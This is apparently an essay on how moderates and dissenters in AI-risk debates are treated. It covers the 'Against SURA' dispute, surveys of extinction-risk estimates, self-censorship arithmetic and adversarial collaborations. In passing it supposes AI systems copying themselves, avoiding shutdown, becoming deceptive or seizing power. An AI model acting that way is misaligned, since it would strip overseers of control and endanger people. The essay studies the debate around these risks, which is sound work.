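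An accelerationist could fairly call that a pause, but there is little record of accelerationists attacking Buterin for it. In *去中心化和民主的差异性防御加速(d/acc)在一年后怎么样了?*, a Chinese translation of his follow-up essay, Buterin (2025) recalled mostly positive reactions to d/acc and some critical ones. When he appeared on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the host advertised a start-up programme called "def/acc". So d/acc fits the pattern only weakly. One reason may be that Buterin was asking which technologies to speed up and who should control them, so readers in either camp could take the parts they liked without changing their view of how fast AI should go.

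### "AI as Normal Technology"

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published "AI as Normal Technology" in April 2025. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world because people first had to redesign factories, retrain workers and rewrite rules. They expected the same delays to give society time to keep AI under control. They wanted governments to make society more resilient to accidents and misuse, and opposed restricting powerful models to a few organizations.

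The safety community's criticism was substantial. In a reply that July, Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project called AI a "profoundly abnormal" technology. They argued that people were already adopting AI unusually fast. They also thought it could speed up AI research inside the labs, where slow-moving hospitals and courts would not hold that research back.

On the other side, Narayanan and Kapoor had more trouble with supporters than with critics. After GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, some people took it as proof that the two had been right. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that anyone persuaded by one disappointing model had probably misunderstood them, because their case did not require AI to stop improving. They also explained that "normal" did not mean mundane or predictable. They said it was hard to find a middle ground between their view and the AI Futures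 Project's, and they saw their own as a separate view of how technology changes society, not a halfway point.

Narayanan and Kapoor made their most important revision that November, in a joint article with members of the AI Futures Project. The two sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology as long as it fell short of a strong form of artificial general intelligence, but that such a system would not be normal if someone built and deployed it soon. They also agreed that nobody had solved how to align AI and that AI should not control critical systems. Narayanan and Kapoor still doubted that such a system would arrive soon, but their forecast now explicitly depended on that doubt.

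Williams still counted Narayanan among the responsible sceptics in November 2026. Events since Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay have challenged some parts of it more than others. AI's success in solving famous mathematics problems does not refute the essay's claim about how quickly hospitals change. But Williams also cites an assessment by the testing group METR, which found that Anthropic's models had been improving at nearly twice their previous rate since October 2025, and that AI itself was probably causing most of the current acceleration. Narayanan and Kapoor's critics had described this feedback loop, which can run inside a company before the rest of the economy has adapted.

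### Jack Clark and David Sacks

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published a talk about being both optimistic about AI and afraid of it. He called AI "a real and mysterious creature" and urged people to take their fear of it seriously. David Sacks, who was then President Trump's AI adviser, responded on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means shaping regulation in one's own favour. Sacks also blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he thought were hurting start-ups.

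Clark said he found the attack perplexing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied at greater length about a week later. He listed policies that the company and the administration agreed on, and said that Anthropic preferred a single national standard to a patchwork of state laws. To answer the charge that Anthropic wanted to crush start-ups, he pointed out that SB 53, the California law it had supported, exempted smaller companies from its main requirements.

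Meanwhile, safety advocates accused the company of recklessly building the thing Clark said he feared. The dispute fits the Bayesian example because a company could have published his talk out of sincere fear, to encourage rules that burden its rivals, or to look careful while racing. Sacks suspected the second motive, and many safety advocates suspected the third.

The rules a company supports can be hard to interpret as evidence of its motives, even though a company that wants to hold back its rivals will avoid rules that mainly burden itself. When a draft AI bill by Anthropic leaked in autumn 2026, Mowshowitz found it stronger than a rival proposal in Congress in some ways and weaker in others. He thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Someone who shared Sacks's suspicion could see the strict parts as an attempt to burden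 competitors, while a safety advocate could see the override as a way for Anthropic to avoid state regulation.

Clark is a moderate only in that his company, Anthropic, warns about AI while building it, which puts it at odds with people who want to do only one of these. His estimate of the danger is not in the middle. As a political opponent, Sacks also had reasons to attack Anthropic that did not depend on what he inferred from the talk. Clark kept his job and Anthropic grew enormously richer, so most of the harm was to its relations with the government.

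### "Against SURA"

At the end of October 2026, Alexander published "Against SURA". He used SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness") for the view that safety-minded companies and countries must stop developing advanced AI even if others continue, and that safety-minded employees must quit regardless of their role or how their company compares with its rivals.

Alexander wanted a global pause, which he called Plan A, but thought it probably would not happen. His backup, Plan C, was for the most careful companies to stay ahead, pause together shortly before AI becomes truly dangerous, and use their lead to make it safe. He objected to SURA because it would wreck Plan C by removing the careful companies and employees from the race.

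Suppose, as an invented example, that Plan A has a 20% chance of happening and would give humanity a 90% chance of survival. If Plan A fails, careful companies (Plan C) give humanity a 60% chance. The overall chance is 66% (20% of 90 plus 80% of 60). If SURA raises the chance of Plan A to 25% but cuts the chance of surviving without it to 50%, the total falls to 60%, and Alexander is right. But if Plan C offers only a 12% chance to begin with, and SURA cuts that by the same proportion, to 10%, the total rises from about 28% to 30%. Two people who both want a global pause can therefore disagree about SURA simply because one has more faith in the careful companies.

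Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, answered that people helping to build something that might kill everyone need a very good reason not to stop. He granted Alexander's strongest point, that Plan A is the best course but may well fail. But he thought reasonable versions of SURA would probably help even Plan C, and that the practical differences between them were smaller than they looked. He also said much of the argument fell below Alexander's own standards.

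A day later, the safety researcher Irving (2026) objected in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that Alexander had attacked a weak version of the idea and had admitted this deep in his post. In Irving's stronger version, one company announces that it has stopped capabilities work, moves the staff to alignment and products, and starts training again if nobody follows. The company can define the pause to suit its own teams, which is easier than negotiating a definition with everyone else. Irving also disputed that companies would more readily agree to pause on condition that others did, because such a promise requires them to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals, which they seldom do.

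The complaint was probably familiar to Alexander. In his earlier dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter of a pause repeatedly explains that it would bind China too, but the opponent keeps arguing against a pause by America alone.

Buterin joined in a month later with *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He called Alexander one of his top five heroes since his teens, then compared Plan C to a nationalistic post by an American technology entrepreneur. He found Alexander's version wiser and better meant, but wrote that "functionally, the two plans amount to basically the exact same thing", because in both the good people race ahead so that the bad people cannot. Alexander had once taught that people should prefer methods that work better for those who are right, such as argument, over methods that work equally well for anyone, such as force. Buterin thought racing, like force, worked equally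 well for anyone, because every competitor believes it is the good one.

Alexander replied that he had always put bargaining first, but that if it failed, he would not ask the better company to stop, just as he would not ask Ukraine to surrender on the grounds that war is evil. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, offered a different comparison. Suppose drug cartels are arming to overthrow the government of Mexico, and a militia arms to overthrow it first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. A government that stopped the cartels would be unlikely to reward the militia. The choice of comparison matters because a careful AI company adds to the danger it wants to prevent, while Ukraine did not create the danger it faces.

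These attacks came mostly from people who were more worried about AI companies than Alexander was. Decker (2026), an awkward ally from the less worried side, agreed with him about SURA in *Three Points About AI Safety*, but also thought that AI had no realistic way of killing everyone for at least three years. Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker promised that his views were independent. A suspicious reader could take this support as a sign that Alexander was moving toward the less worried side. Only weeks earlier, however, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) had told Pinker, who doubts that AI is so dangerous, that his public writing on it was "dishonorable". Alexander was in disputes with both sides, but he had started the one with Pinker, and the two disputes were about different questions.

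### What criticism from both sides proves

If both camps criticize every view except their own, they will criticize a moderate position whether it is right or wrong. Their criticism is then no evidence either way, though moderates sometimes take comfort in it. A view also cannot be right merely because it lies between two others, since which positions count as moderate changes over time. A global pause was a fringe demand in the safety community before 2023, and by 2026 it was part of Alexander's moderate position.

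Critics on opposite sides may also have good points. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* lists common objections to a published scenario, including that it is still too fast and that it is far too slow. Those two can't both be true, but it also lists the objections that America would never agree to the plan and that China would never agree to it. Either of these could make the plan fail, and neither is about how moderate the plan is.

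The four cases differ in how personal the criticism was. Sacks attacked Anthropic's motives. Irving addressed Alexander's reasoning. Pace said he did not want to win just because so many people were criticizing Alexander at once. Pace found Alexander's position deeply distasteful but had not forgotten Alexander's virtues, and he did not think it bad form for Alexander not to reply.

The moderate view still reached readers. "Against SURA" scored highly on LessWrong, and so did Irving's rebuttal, with 438 points. Alexander believed that rationalists and effective altruists had reached a consensus in favour of SURA, but his score is hard to reconcile with that. A moderate view can also bring status. Katja Grace found that the people around her treated worry about over-regulation as the sophisticated position, and Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made theirs the best-known academic alternative to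 forecasts of imminent superintelligence. None of the men in these four cases is known to have lost a job over his position.

But all of them were already well known, which puts them closer to the second row of the table than to the first. A junior researcher who made Alexander's argument would start with less trust and get fewer thoughtful replies. Both sides may also attack famous moderates simply because both sides read them.

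Groups that push moderates out also lose people who could persuade other members. *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes a similar split, between researchers who study AI's present harms and those who fear losing control of it. It warns that sorting into two camps leaves fewer "surprising validators", people whose support for an idea is persuasive because listeners would have expected them to oppose it. A techno-optimist who asks for a safety law can persuade other techno-optimists, but only while they still see the speaker as one of their own.

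## How large the costs are and whether they distort risk estimates

Elmore, Carlsmith, Turner and Alexander are well known, and their experiences don't show how often ordinary members suffer socially for dissenting. Measuring that would require a sample that includes members who never wrote about how others treated them. Surveys of effective altruists come closest, although the people who ran them were mostly interested in other questions.

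### What community surveys asked

Rethink Priorities surveyed 398 effective altruists around the end of 2023, a year after the collapse of FTX. *Updates on community health survey results*, by Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, reports that their average satisfaction with the community was 6.77 out of 10, slightly below the 6.99 of late 2022. About 39% had become less engaged over the past year and 29% more engaged.

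Of the 398, 304 gave reasons for being dissatisfied. About 16% of those 304, or roughly 49 people, cited too much focus on AI, existential risk or future generations as a very important reason. Slightly more cited the movement's leaders (20%) or its record on diversity and fairness (19%). But people can dislike a movement's priorities without having lost anything by saying so. Some complained of groupthink and undue deference, which is more relevant, but this is a judgement of how the community reasons and doesn't show what happened to people who challenged it.

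The survey does give a rough upper limit on how many respondents suffered one severe outcome, being driven away from the movement's events by a dispute about AI, because only 5.5% had stopped attending for any reason. Moss and colleagues warn that people who had left would be much less likely to answer. Even among those who did answer, people who came through a mailing list of past respondents were more satisfied than those who came from elsewhere, mainly the EA Forum.

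The 2019 round asked about people who had left. About 27% of respondents knew someone who had drifted away from the movement. The reasons they gave most often were a lack of interest (31%) and bad experiences with other effective altruists (30%), and 25% mentioned a lack of friends or community who shared the interest. These reasons are second-hand, and a bad experience could be a quarrel about AI, an unwanted advance or a rude remark. In the 2024 round, 86% thought they would probably still be involved in three years, but again only people who had stayed answered.

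None of these surveys reports a question about whether members had kept quiet about their view of AI risk, or what they lost by speaking. Nobody seems to have asked accelerationists these questions either. So there is no reliable figure for how many people in either community censor themselves, or how many dissenters lose friends, grants or jobs.

Surveys of the safety community's leaders have asked what they believe but not whether they feel free to say it. In February 2026, the organisers of an invitation-only meeting on existential risk surveyed the people due to attend, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. Their estimates of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. On average, they also very slightly favoured devoting less of the community's effort to the risk of AI systems seizing power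 for themselves, which is an unorthodox answer from such a group. This preference came almost entirely from those who expected powerful AI later.

One critic on the EA Forum objected that the organisers had invited people partly for sharing an outlook, given them essays by some of its most central figures, and then polled them. An organiser replied that attendees' votes had soon determined which essays were prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading any. Another reader suggested that a better test of diversity would be whether the organisers had invited the sharpest critics from each faction. Surveying only invitees also leaves out people who are no longer invited.

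### Why known cases mislead

The worst accounts of mistreatment are the most likely to become public. The anonymous reader of Transformer who described being made to feel crazy had a reason to write, whereas a new employee who doubted the danger and got along fine with everyone would probably not have thought to comment. Such complaints may well be true, but nobody can tell how many uneventful cases there are for each one.

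People who expected a heavy penalty and said nothing are missing too, and their absence makes dissent look safer than it is. An invented example shows both errors. Suppose 250 people hold an unpopular view of AI risk. Fifty of them could lose a visa or a shared house, and keep quiet. If they had spoken, 30 would have suffered a serious loss. The other 200 speak, and 20 of them suffer a serious loss. Ten of those 20 write about their experience, and so do ten of the 180 to whom nothing much happened.

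| Group | People | Serious loss | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those who published an account | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| Everyone who spoke | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| Everyone with the view, if all had spoken | 250 | 50 | 20% |

Published accounts make dissent look far more dangerous than it is. A researcher who interviewed everyone who spoke up would underestimate the danger, because the people most at risk chose to stay silent.

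Loud dissenters may also be disliked for other reasons. Elmore's lost friendships may owe something to her insults as well as her support for a pause, and someone equally harsh in defence of the majority view might also have lost friends. Dissenters are probably more abrasive than average, since people who care little about being liked find it easier to disagree in public. If so, part of the apparent penalty for dissent is a penalty for abrasiveness. But being shunned for an opinion may also make people angrier.

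### What a good study would compare

A researcher could confidentially record a few hundred people's views of AI risk, then track their jobs, grants, invitations and friendships for several years, including those of anyone who left the field. The most important comparisons would be between dissenters who spoke out and two other groups. Comparing them with colleagues who privately agreed but kept quiet would show how speaking out affected them. A comparison with members who defended the majority view just as loudly would help distinguish the effect of the opinion from the effect of how it was expressed. Both comparisons would have to match people on seniority and quality of work, but quality is hard to judge without asking the colleagues whose fairness is in doubt.

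Funders could test whether an applicant's stated P(doom) affects grant reviewers' scores. They could write two versions of a proposal that differ only in that number, say 2% and 40%, and randomly assign each reviewer one version. If the project's value did not depend on the number, a difference in scores would be evidence that the applicant's view influenced reviewers, which complaints alone could not establish.

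People who hide their views may also deny hiding them when asked directly. A *list experiment* avoids this problem by letting respondents answer without admitting to anything individually. Half of them see four harmless statements and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus a fifth, such as "I have kept quiet about my view of AI risk to avoid losing friends or work." If the first group's average is 2.1 and the second group's is 2.4, about 30% of people have kept quiet.

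This protection requires a large sample. If answers within each group typically vary by about one statement, a survey needs 1,600 respondents to get within ten percentage points of the true share. With 398, the number in the Rethink Priorities survey, the margin would be about 20 points, so an estimate of 30% would be consistent with a true share anywhere from 10% to 50%.

A researcher could also ask a random half of a group for anonymous estimates of the risk and the other half for estimates with their names attached. The difference between the averages would measure the distortion directly. But estimates of P(doom) vary so widely that with 59 people, the number who answered before the February meeting, only a distortion of more than about 12 points would be distinguishable from chance. The field's leadership may be too small for a good experiment.

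### How silence shifts an average

Even without knowing how many people keep quiet, one can work out how much damage their silence would do. Take 100 researchers, of whom 40 privately put the risk at 2%, 40 at 10% and 20 at 50%. The mean of their private estimates is 14.8%:

(40 × 2% + 40 × 10% + 20 × 50%) / 100 = 14.8%

If half of the lowest group says nothing, the mean rises to 18% among the remaining 80 people, while the median (the middle estimate) stays at 10%. Silencing high estimates produces the opposite error. If half of the people who estimate 50% say nothing, the mean falls to 10.9%.

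| Who stays silent | Estimates left | Mean | Median | Share at 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 14.8% | 10% | 60% |
| Half of those at 2% | 80 | 18.0% | 10% | 75% |
| All of those at 2% | 60 | 23.3% | 10% | 100% |
| Half of those at 50% | 90 | 10.9% | 10% | 56% |
| All of those at 50% | 80 | 6.0% | 6% | 50% |
| Half of each | 70 | 13.4% | 10% | 71% |

Ten silent pessimists shift the mean more than 20 silent optimists do, because 50% is much further from the average than 2% is. The median is more stable, but it also shifts in the fifth row, to halfway between 2% and 10%. The share of people at 10% or more, a popular figure in headlines, is sensitive to silence among optimists.

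If the 20 optimists in the second row said 10% instead of saying nothing (preference falsification), the mean would be 16.4%. This error is smaller than the one caused by silence, but harder to spot because all 100 people appear to have answered.

Research on the spiral of silence suggests how large the distortion might realistically be. If its average gap in willingness to speak (45% against 55%) applied to the researchers who put the risk at 2%, the mean estimate would rise only from 14.8% to 15.8%. With the wider gap found among family and friends (33% against 67%), it would rise to about 18%. A community in which colleagues are also housemates may be closer to the second case. Either way, the error is at most a few percentage points, which would matter to a forecaster but would change few people's minds about whether to take AI risk seriously.

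Both kinds of silence may occur in the same community, depending on who is listening. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces one person's account, a post in which Jacob Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. A reader commenting on an older survey, *Existential risk from AI survey results*, suggested that its estimates might differ from others because people are more willing to attach their names to low numbers, though the reader thought chance and the surveyor's job at MIRI might also explain part of the difference. If Coxon and the reader are right, a researcher might shade an estimate upwards at a party in Berkeley and downwards in a newspaper.

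### Asking researchers outside the community

If social pressure produced the safety community's high estimates, people who don't face that pressure should give low ones. The best test so far is AI Impacts' survey of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and journals, which it has run since 2016. The 2024 round was published in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Over half of the respondents gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, according to Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. About 72% thought that AI safety research should have a higher priority.

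Most of these people were academics, and few of them can have had a landlord, partner or main funder in the safety community. The result also held in the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the wording of the question.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* discusses the limits of the sample for the 2023 round. About 15% of the roughly 20,000 researchers it wrote to took part. Safety researchers were probably more likely than others to answer, and a handful wrote in to check that like-minded colleagues had been invited. But the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts paid people to take part, so those with no interest in extinction also had a reason to answer. Only 10.3% of respondents said that the social effects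 of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs. Suppose the same share applied in 2024, and that the 51% of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance included everyone with that interest. Excluding the interested group would then lower the figure from just over half to about 45%.

Nonrespondents are a bigger worry because there are so many of them. If the 2024 response rate was also 15%, and only 20% of nonrespondents would have given a 10% chance or more, the true share among everyone invited would be about 25%. No calculation can rule this out, but the best evidence against it is that in 2023, respondents who had thought little or very little about the subject gave a median of 5%, the same as respondents as a whole. If enthusiasm for the topic had drawn people into the survey and raised the result, the uninterested respondents should have given lower numbers.

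Critics object more to the questions than to the sample. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* complained that asking researchers for a probability of extinction slants the result. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint in *What are AI researchers worried about?* In the summer of 2024, they instead asked AI researchers an open question about what one thing most worried them about AI. Of the 4,260 people in the final sample, 3,718 wrote an answer. Only 3% named an existential risk. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, followed by misuse and misinformation. In the full sample, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

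That survey has weaknesses of its own. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started the survey, and the final sample was 4.3% of those invited. They also sorted the answers into about 50 categories, so no single worry could score very high. Another 4% of answers fell under alignment and control, which many safety researchers would count as the same fear.

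The two surveys can both be right. A researcher might put a 10% chance on extinction some day and still worry most about faked videos, which already exist. But someone who really believed there was a 10% chance that everyone will die would probably mention it when asked for their greatest worry. Many respondents to the AI Impacts survey may therefore hold their estimates loosely, having given a percentage because they had to. Their answers show that academics don't dismiss the danger, but are weaker evidence that academics believe in it as the safety community does.

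### Whether outside agreement answers the charge of groupthink

The AI Impacts surveys count heavily against the strongest version of the charge, that nobody would take extinction seriously without friends who insisted on it. Thousands of people outside these social circles, many with careers that depend on AI's reputation, gave estimates of the risk that are far from negligible. Bengio's account of playing down the danger suggests that machine learning researchers also faced pressure in the other direction.

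Agreement between AI researchers and the safety community is weaker evidence if one group learned its opinion from the other. AI researchers read the news, and the safety community has spent years and a good deal of money spreading its ideas. The median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both the 2016 and 2023 surveys, which is some reassurance because the first survey came long before ChatGPT made the subject famous. But books and newspapers had already discussed the idea by 2016, so even those answers were not fully independent.

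Outside agreement also supports only the part of the estimate that outsiders share. The 59 leaders questioned in February 2026 gave a median of 25%, and none went below 5%, which was the median among AI researchers in 2023. Silence among optimists is unlikely to explain the whole gap. In the example of 100 researchers, the private mean is close to the 16.2% that AI researchers averaged on one question in 2023. Raising the published mean to 34% would require silencing all 40 people at 2% and about two-thirds of those at 10%.

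Self-selection can raise a group's risk estimates much more easily than social pressure can. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard that gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before the event began. People who thought the danger small mostly had no reason to come, so the estimate was high without anyone having to punish optimists. The comparison with AI researchers is loose, because the organisers altered the question slightly and asked it more than two years later. People who choose a career in AI safety have selected themselves far more strongly than people who go to a talk. What looks like enforced agreement may therefore be mostly the result of who joined, though a group that formed this way can still be hard on a member who later changes their mind.

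*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical than staff at frontier labs that it would lead to explosive progress. This gap could reflect lab staff's better knowledge, since they see unreleased models that academics do not, or the influence of spending their days among people who expect such progress, and the interviews cannot separate the two.

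Events since then favour those who expected fast progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that AI experts had underestimated the pace of progress, and that superforecasters, people with excellent records in predicting world events, had underestimated it by more. Only the heads of AI companies had overestimated it, and only slightly. Some outsiders' low estimates of AI risk may therefore have rested on a mistake about timing. An academic who thought powerful AI was 30% likely within ten years, and 20% likely to cause a catastrophe if it came, would have reported a 6% risk. Raising the first figure to 80% gives 16%, without any change in how dangerous the academic thinks the technology is.

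This strengthens the safety community's case on the half of the question that can be checked. Its members' other belief, that such systems would probably escape human control or be put to catastrophic use, has no comparable record of forecasts to score. People still depend heavily on one another's judgement about this second belief, and silencing doubts about it would do the most harm. Support for caution has meanwhile spread well beyond the community. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. A person can favour this with a P(doom) of 5% or 50%, so the result is little help in judging which number is closer to the truth.

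## Attempts to make disagreement cheaper

Whistleblower law and conflict-of-interest rules do little for someone who just holds an unpopular opinion about AI, so members of the safety community have tried other ways to help dissenters. In terms of Kuran's model, a prize increases what a critic can gain by speaking honestly, and anonymity makes punishment less likely. Separate votes on quality and agreement, and debates with agreed rules, can make opposition easier to bear.

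### Prizes for criticism

In September 2022 the Future Fund, a charity financed mainly by the founder of FTX, offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that informed its basic assumptions about AI or that a panel of superforecasters found informative. Daily Nous' *Change Their Minds, Win Money* (2022) publicized the contest among academic philosophers, few of whom depended on the AI safety community for friends or funding.

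FTX filed for bankruptcy about six weeks before the deadline. Nick Beckstead, who had worked at the fund, wrote that entrants were now very unlikely to receive any money. One entrant, who posted *Will AI Worldview Prize funding be replaced?* on the EA Forum, had already spent a couple of weeks on research and planned to spend five more. Open Philanthropy (2022) then announced its own contest and accepted work posted since the Future Fund launched its contest, so entrants did not have to start again.

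Effective altruists had held a broader contest that summer, for criticism of any part of their movement. *Announcing a contest* invited people to nominate other writers' work as well as their own, so outsiders could win without joining the forum. The judges gave $120,000 to 31 of the 341 entries. Alex Bates won $25,000 for two essays on how the charity evaluator GiveWell and others handle uncertainty. Lukas Gloor and Jennifer Lin each won $20,000, Gloor for an essay on population ethics and Lin for a review of an influential forecast of when human-level AI would arrive. David Thorstad, the philosopher who doubts runaway machine intelligence, received $1,000 for a paper on existential risk, and a reader whose comment argued against the paper also received $1,000.

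Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest was only about AI. Schukraft, in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reported 135 entries and six winners:

| Winner | Prize | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | $50,000 | Financial markets do not expect transformative AI within 30 years |
| Quintin Pope | $50,000 | Human evolution is no evidence that AI will suddenly escape its training |
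| David Wheaton | $37,500 | AI is less than 1% likely to become deceptive by default |
| Zach Freitas-Groff | $37,500 | Comparable past events can give a starting estimate of the risk |
| Michael Cohen | $25,000 | AI that learns by imitating people is probably safe |
| Alex Bates | $25,000 | Forecasts of AI risk should take more account of uncertainty |

When a reader asked on the EA Forum whether the winning essays had changed Open Philanthropy's views, an employee replied that they had not collectively moved even the judges' views "a ton". The judges had wanted the best challenges to their opinions, so the winners were unsurprisingly more sceptical than the judges. Rewarding sceptics can also draw criticism from a funder's own side, as when another reader was upset that the choice of winners made it look as if Open Philanthropy now thought the danger less urgent.

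Prizes are a poor substitute for a salary. Open Philanthropy's $225,000 in prizes came to about $1,670 per entry. Someone with an average chance of winning who spent seven 40-hour weeks on an essay, as the Future Fund entrant had planned to, could expect about $6 an hour.

Long-term funding can do more. Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, for a 2022 tournament in which generalist forecasters and specialists had disagreed sharply about risks to humanity. Schukraft called the tournament's results the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's view of AI. Open Philanthropy had by then recommended $6.3 million over three years for the institute's research, 28 times the total it gave the six winning entries.

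### Separate votes for quality and agreement

Readers on LessWrong and the EA Forum can cast two votes on a comment, one for quality and one for agreement, and only the quality vote affects the writer's karma. If a sceptical comment ends at 30 for quality and −20 for agreement, its writer can see that readers valued it even though most of them thought it was wrong. With a single vote, the same comment might have been downvoted until few people saw it.

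Voting takes one click and doesn't reveal who voted, so the agreement score can also expose hidden doubt. Someone who would never write a sceptical comment can still vote to agree with one. In Granovetter's terms, this lets people with high thresholds show that they exist. But the next doubter who sees a score of −20 learns that many people disagree, which might discourage them.

The system depends on readers using the two votes as intended. Matthew Barnett's defence of Mechanize fell to −1 even though readers could register disagreement separately. LessWrong posts still get a single score, so a long sceptical essay has less protection than a comment. Nobody seems to have tested whether the second vote made readers less likely to mark down opinions they dislike. A researcher could compare the quality scores of unpopular comments before and after the change.

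### Anonymous critics

Two of the seven runners-up in the 2022 criticism contest, who each won $5,000, used anonymous accounts. One criticized Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends animal charities, and the other criticized the Centre for Effective Altruism. Several judges had ties to the centre, and judges with a conflict of interest stood aside. The panel praised the detail in both essays but noticed minor errors in the one about Animal Charity Evaluators.

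Readers could check much of what these critics wrote against the organisations' published work, but a personal story is harder to check. The anonymous Transformer reader who described ostracism at safety organisations may have been telling the truth, but nobody else could tell whether the writer had worked at one or had a grudge against it.

The details that make a story believable can also identify its author. An employee who describes a meeting of six people narrows the possible sources to six. The Forecasting Research Institute changed quotations from participants in one study to American English so that their spelling would not identify them.

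A writer who keeps a pseudonym for years, as titotal has, can build a reputation under it, but cannot use that reputation to get a job or a grant without telling somebody who they are. Anonymous dissent also encourages others less, because it shows that someone has doubts but not that a person can express them under their own name and keep their friends.

### Sceptics and worried experts argue for eight weeks

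Opponents can also agree to work through a dispute together, a method called adversarial collaboration. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, published in 2024, describes one between 11 sceptics and 11 experts worried about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other effective altruists recommended the worried experts.

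For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31 hours. Both groups estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The table shows each group's median answers.

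| Question | Sceptics | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of existential catastrophe by 2100, before the project | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after the project | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI that outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

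The worried group's median estimate fell by a fifth, but not all of the drop came from arguments. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said this was because policymakers and the public had paid more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The worried group's final estimate was still more than 160 times the sceptics'.

Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so their disagreement was not simply a misunderstanding. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones.

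The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Forecasting Research Institute staff calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

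Their illustration of a fairly informative crux helps to explain why. A sceptic who puts the risk at 1% thinks some warning sign is 20% likely to appear. The sceptic would raise the estimate to 3.37% if it appeared and lower it to 0.41% if it did not:

0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% ≈ 1%

After the warning sign, the sceptic's P(doom) would still be far below 25%. Some sceptics nonetheless considered a 1% risk alarming. One thought it called for the same policies as a 25% risk, so people can disagree widely about P(doom) and much less about what to do.

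Both groups also thought that learning whether their own peers had changed their minds would be highly informative. The institute's researchers suspected that participants would mostly treat a peer's change of mind as a sign of new evidence, not as pressure to conform, but could not separate the two. In either case, people who hide their doubts withhold information that might have changed their peers' minds.

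The sceptics were mostly outsiders with little to fear from the worried group, yet weeks of discussion barely changed their views. This suggests that much of the disagreement over AI risk would survive even if dissent had no social consequences. The result is weaker evidence about the worried participants, who still had friends and colleagues to go back to. Rosenberg (2025) returned to the limits of this kind of collaboration in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

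### Two private debates

Seth Herd and cousin_it, who had argued in LessWrong comment sections, tried a much smaller version. Each privately sent the other a statement, and they revised these in response to each other until both were willing to stop and publish.

In their first debate, *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few*, cousin_it and Herd exchanged about ten rounds of drafts over a month and still disagreed. cousin_it argued that rulers with absolute power have usually treated their subjects badly, so it would be safer for many people to control powerful AI. Herd thought that most people are basically kind and that a completely secure ruler would have little reason to be cruel. He considered it more dangerous to give everyone an AI that could take over the world. He later thought they had mostly been making separate points. Both would have preferred that nobody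 build such an obedient AI.

Herd and cousin_it (2026) used the same method for a different question in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* This time they convinced each other on many points and wrote that their positions "converged a lot".

The format probably helped. Each person could drop a weak argument without an audience and had only one critic to answer, whereas a sceptic who posts an essay may face many. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because the same two people had used the format before without agreeing.

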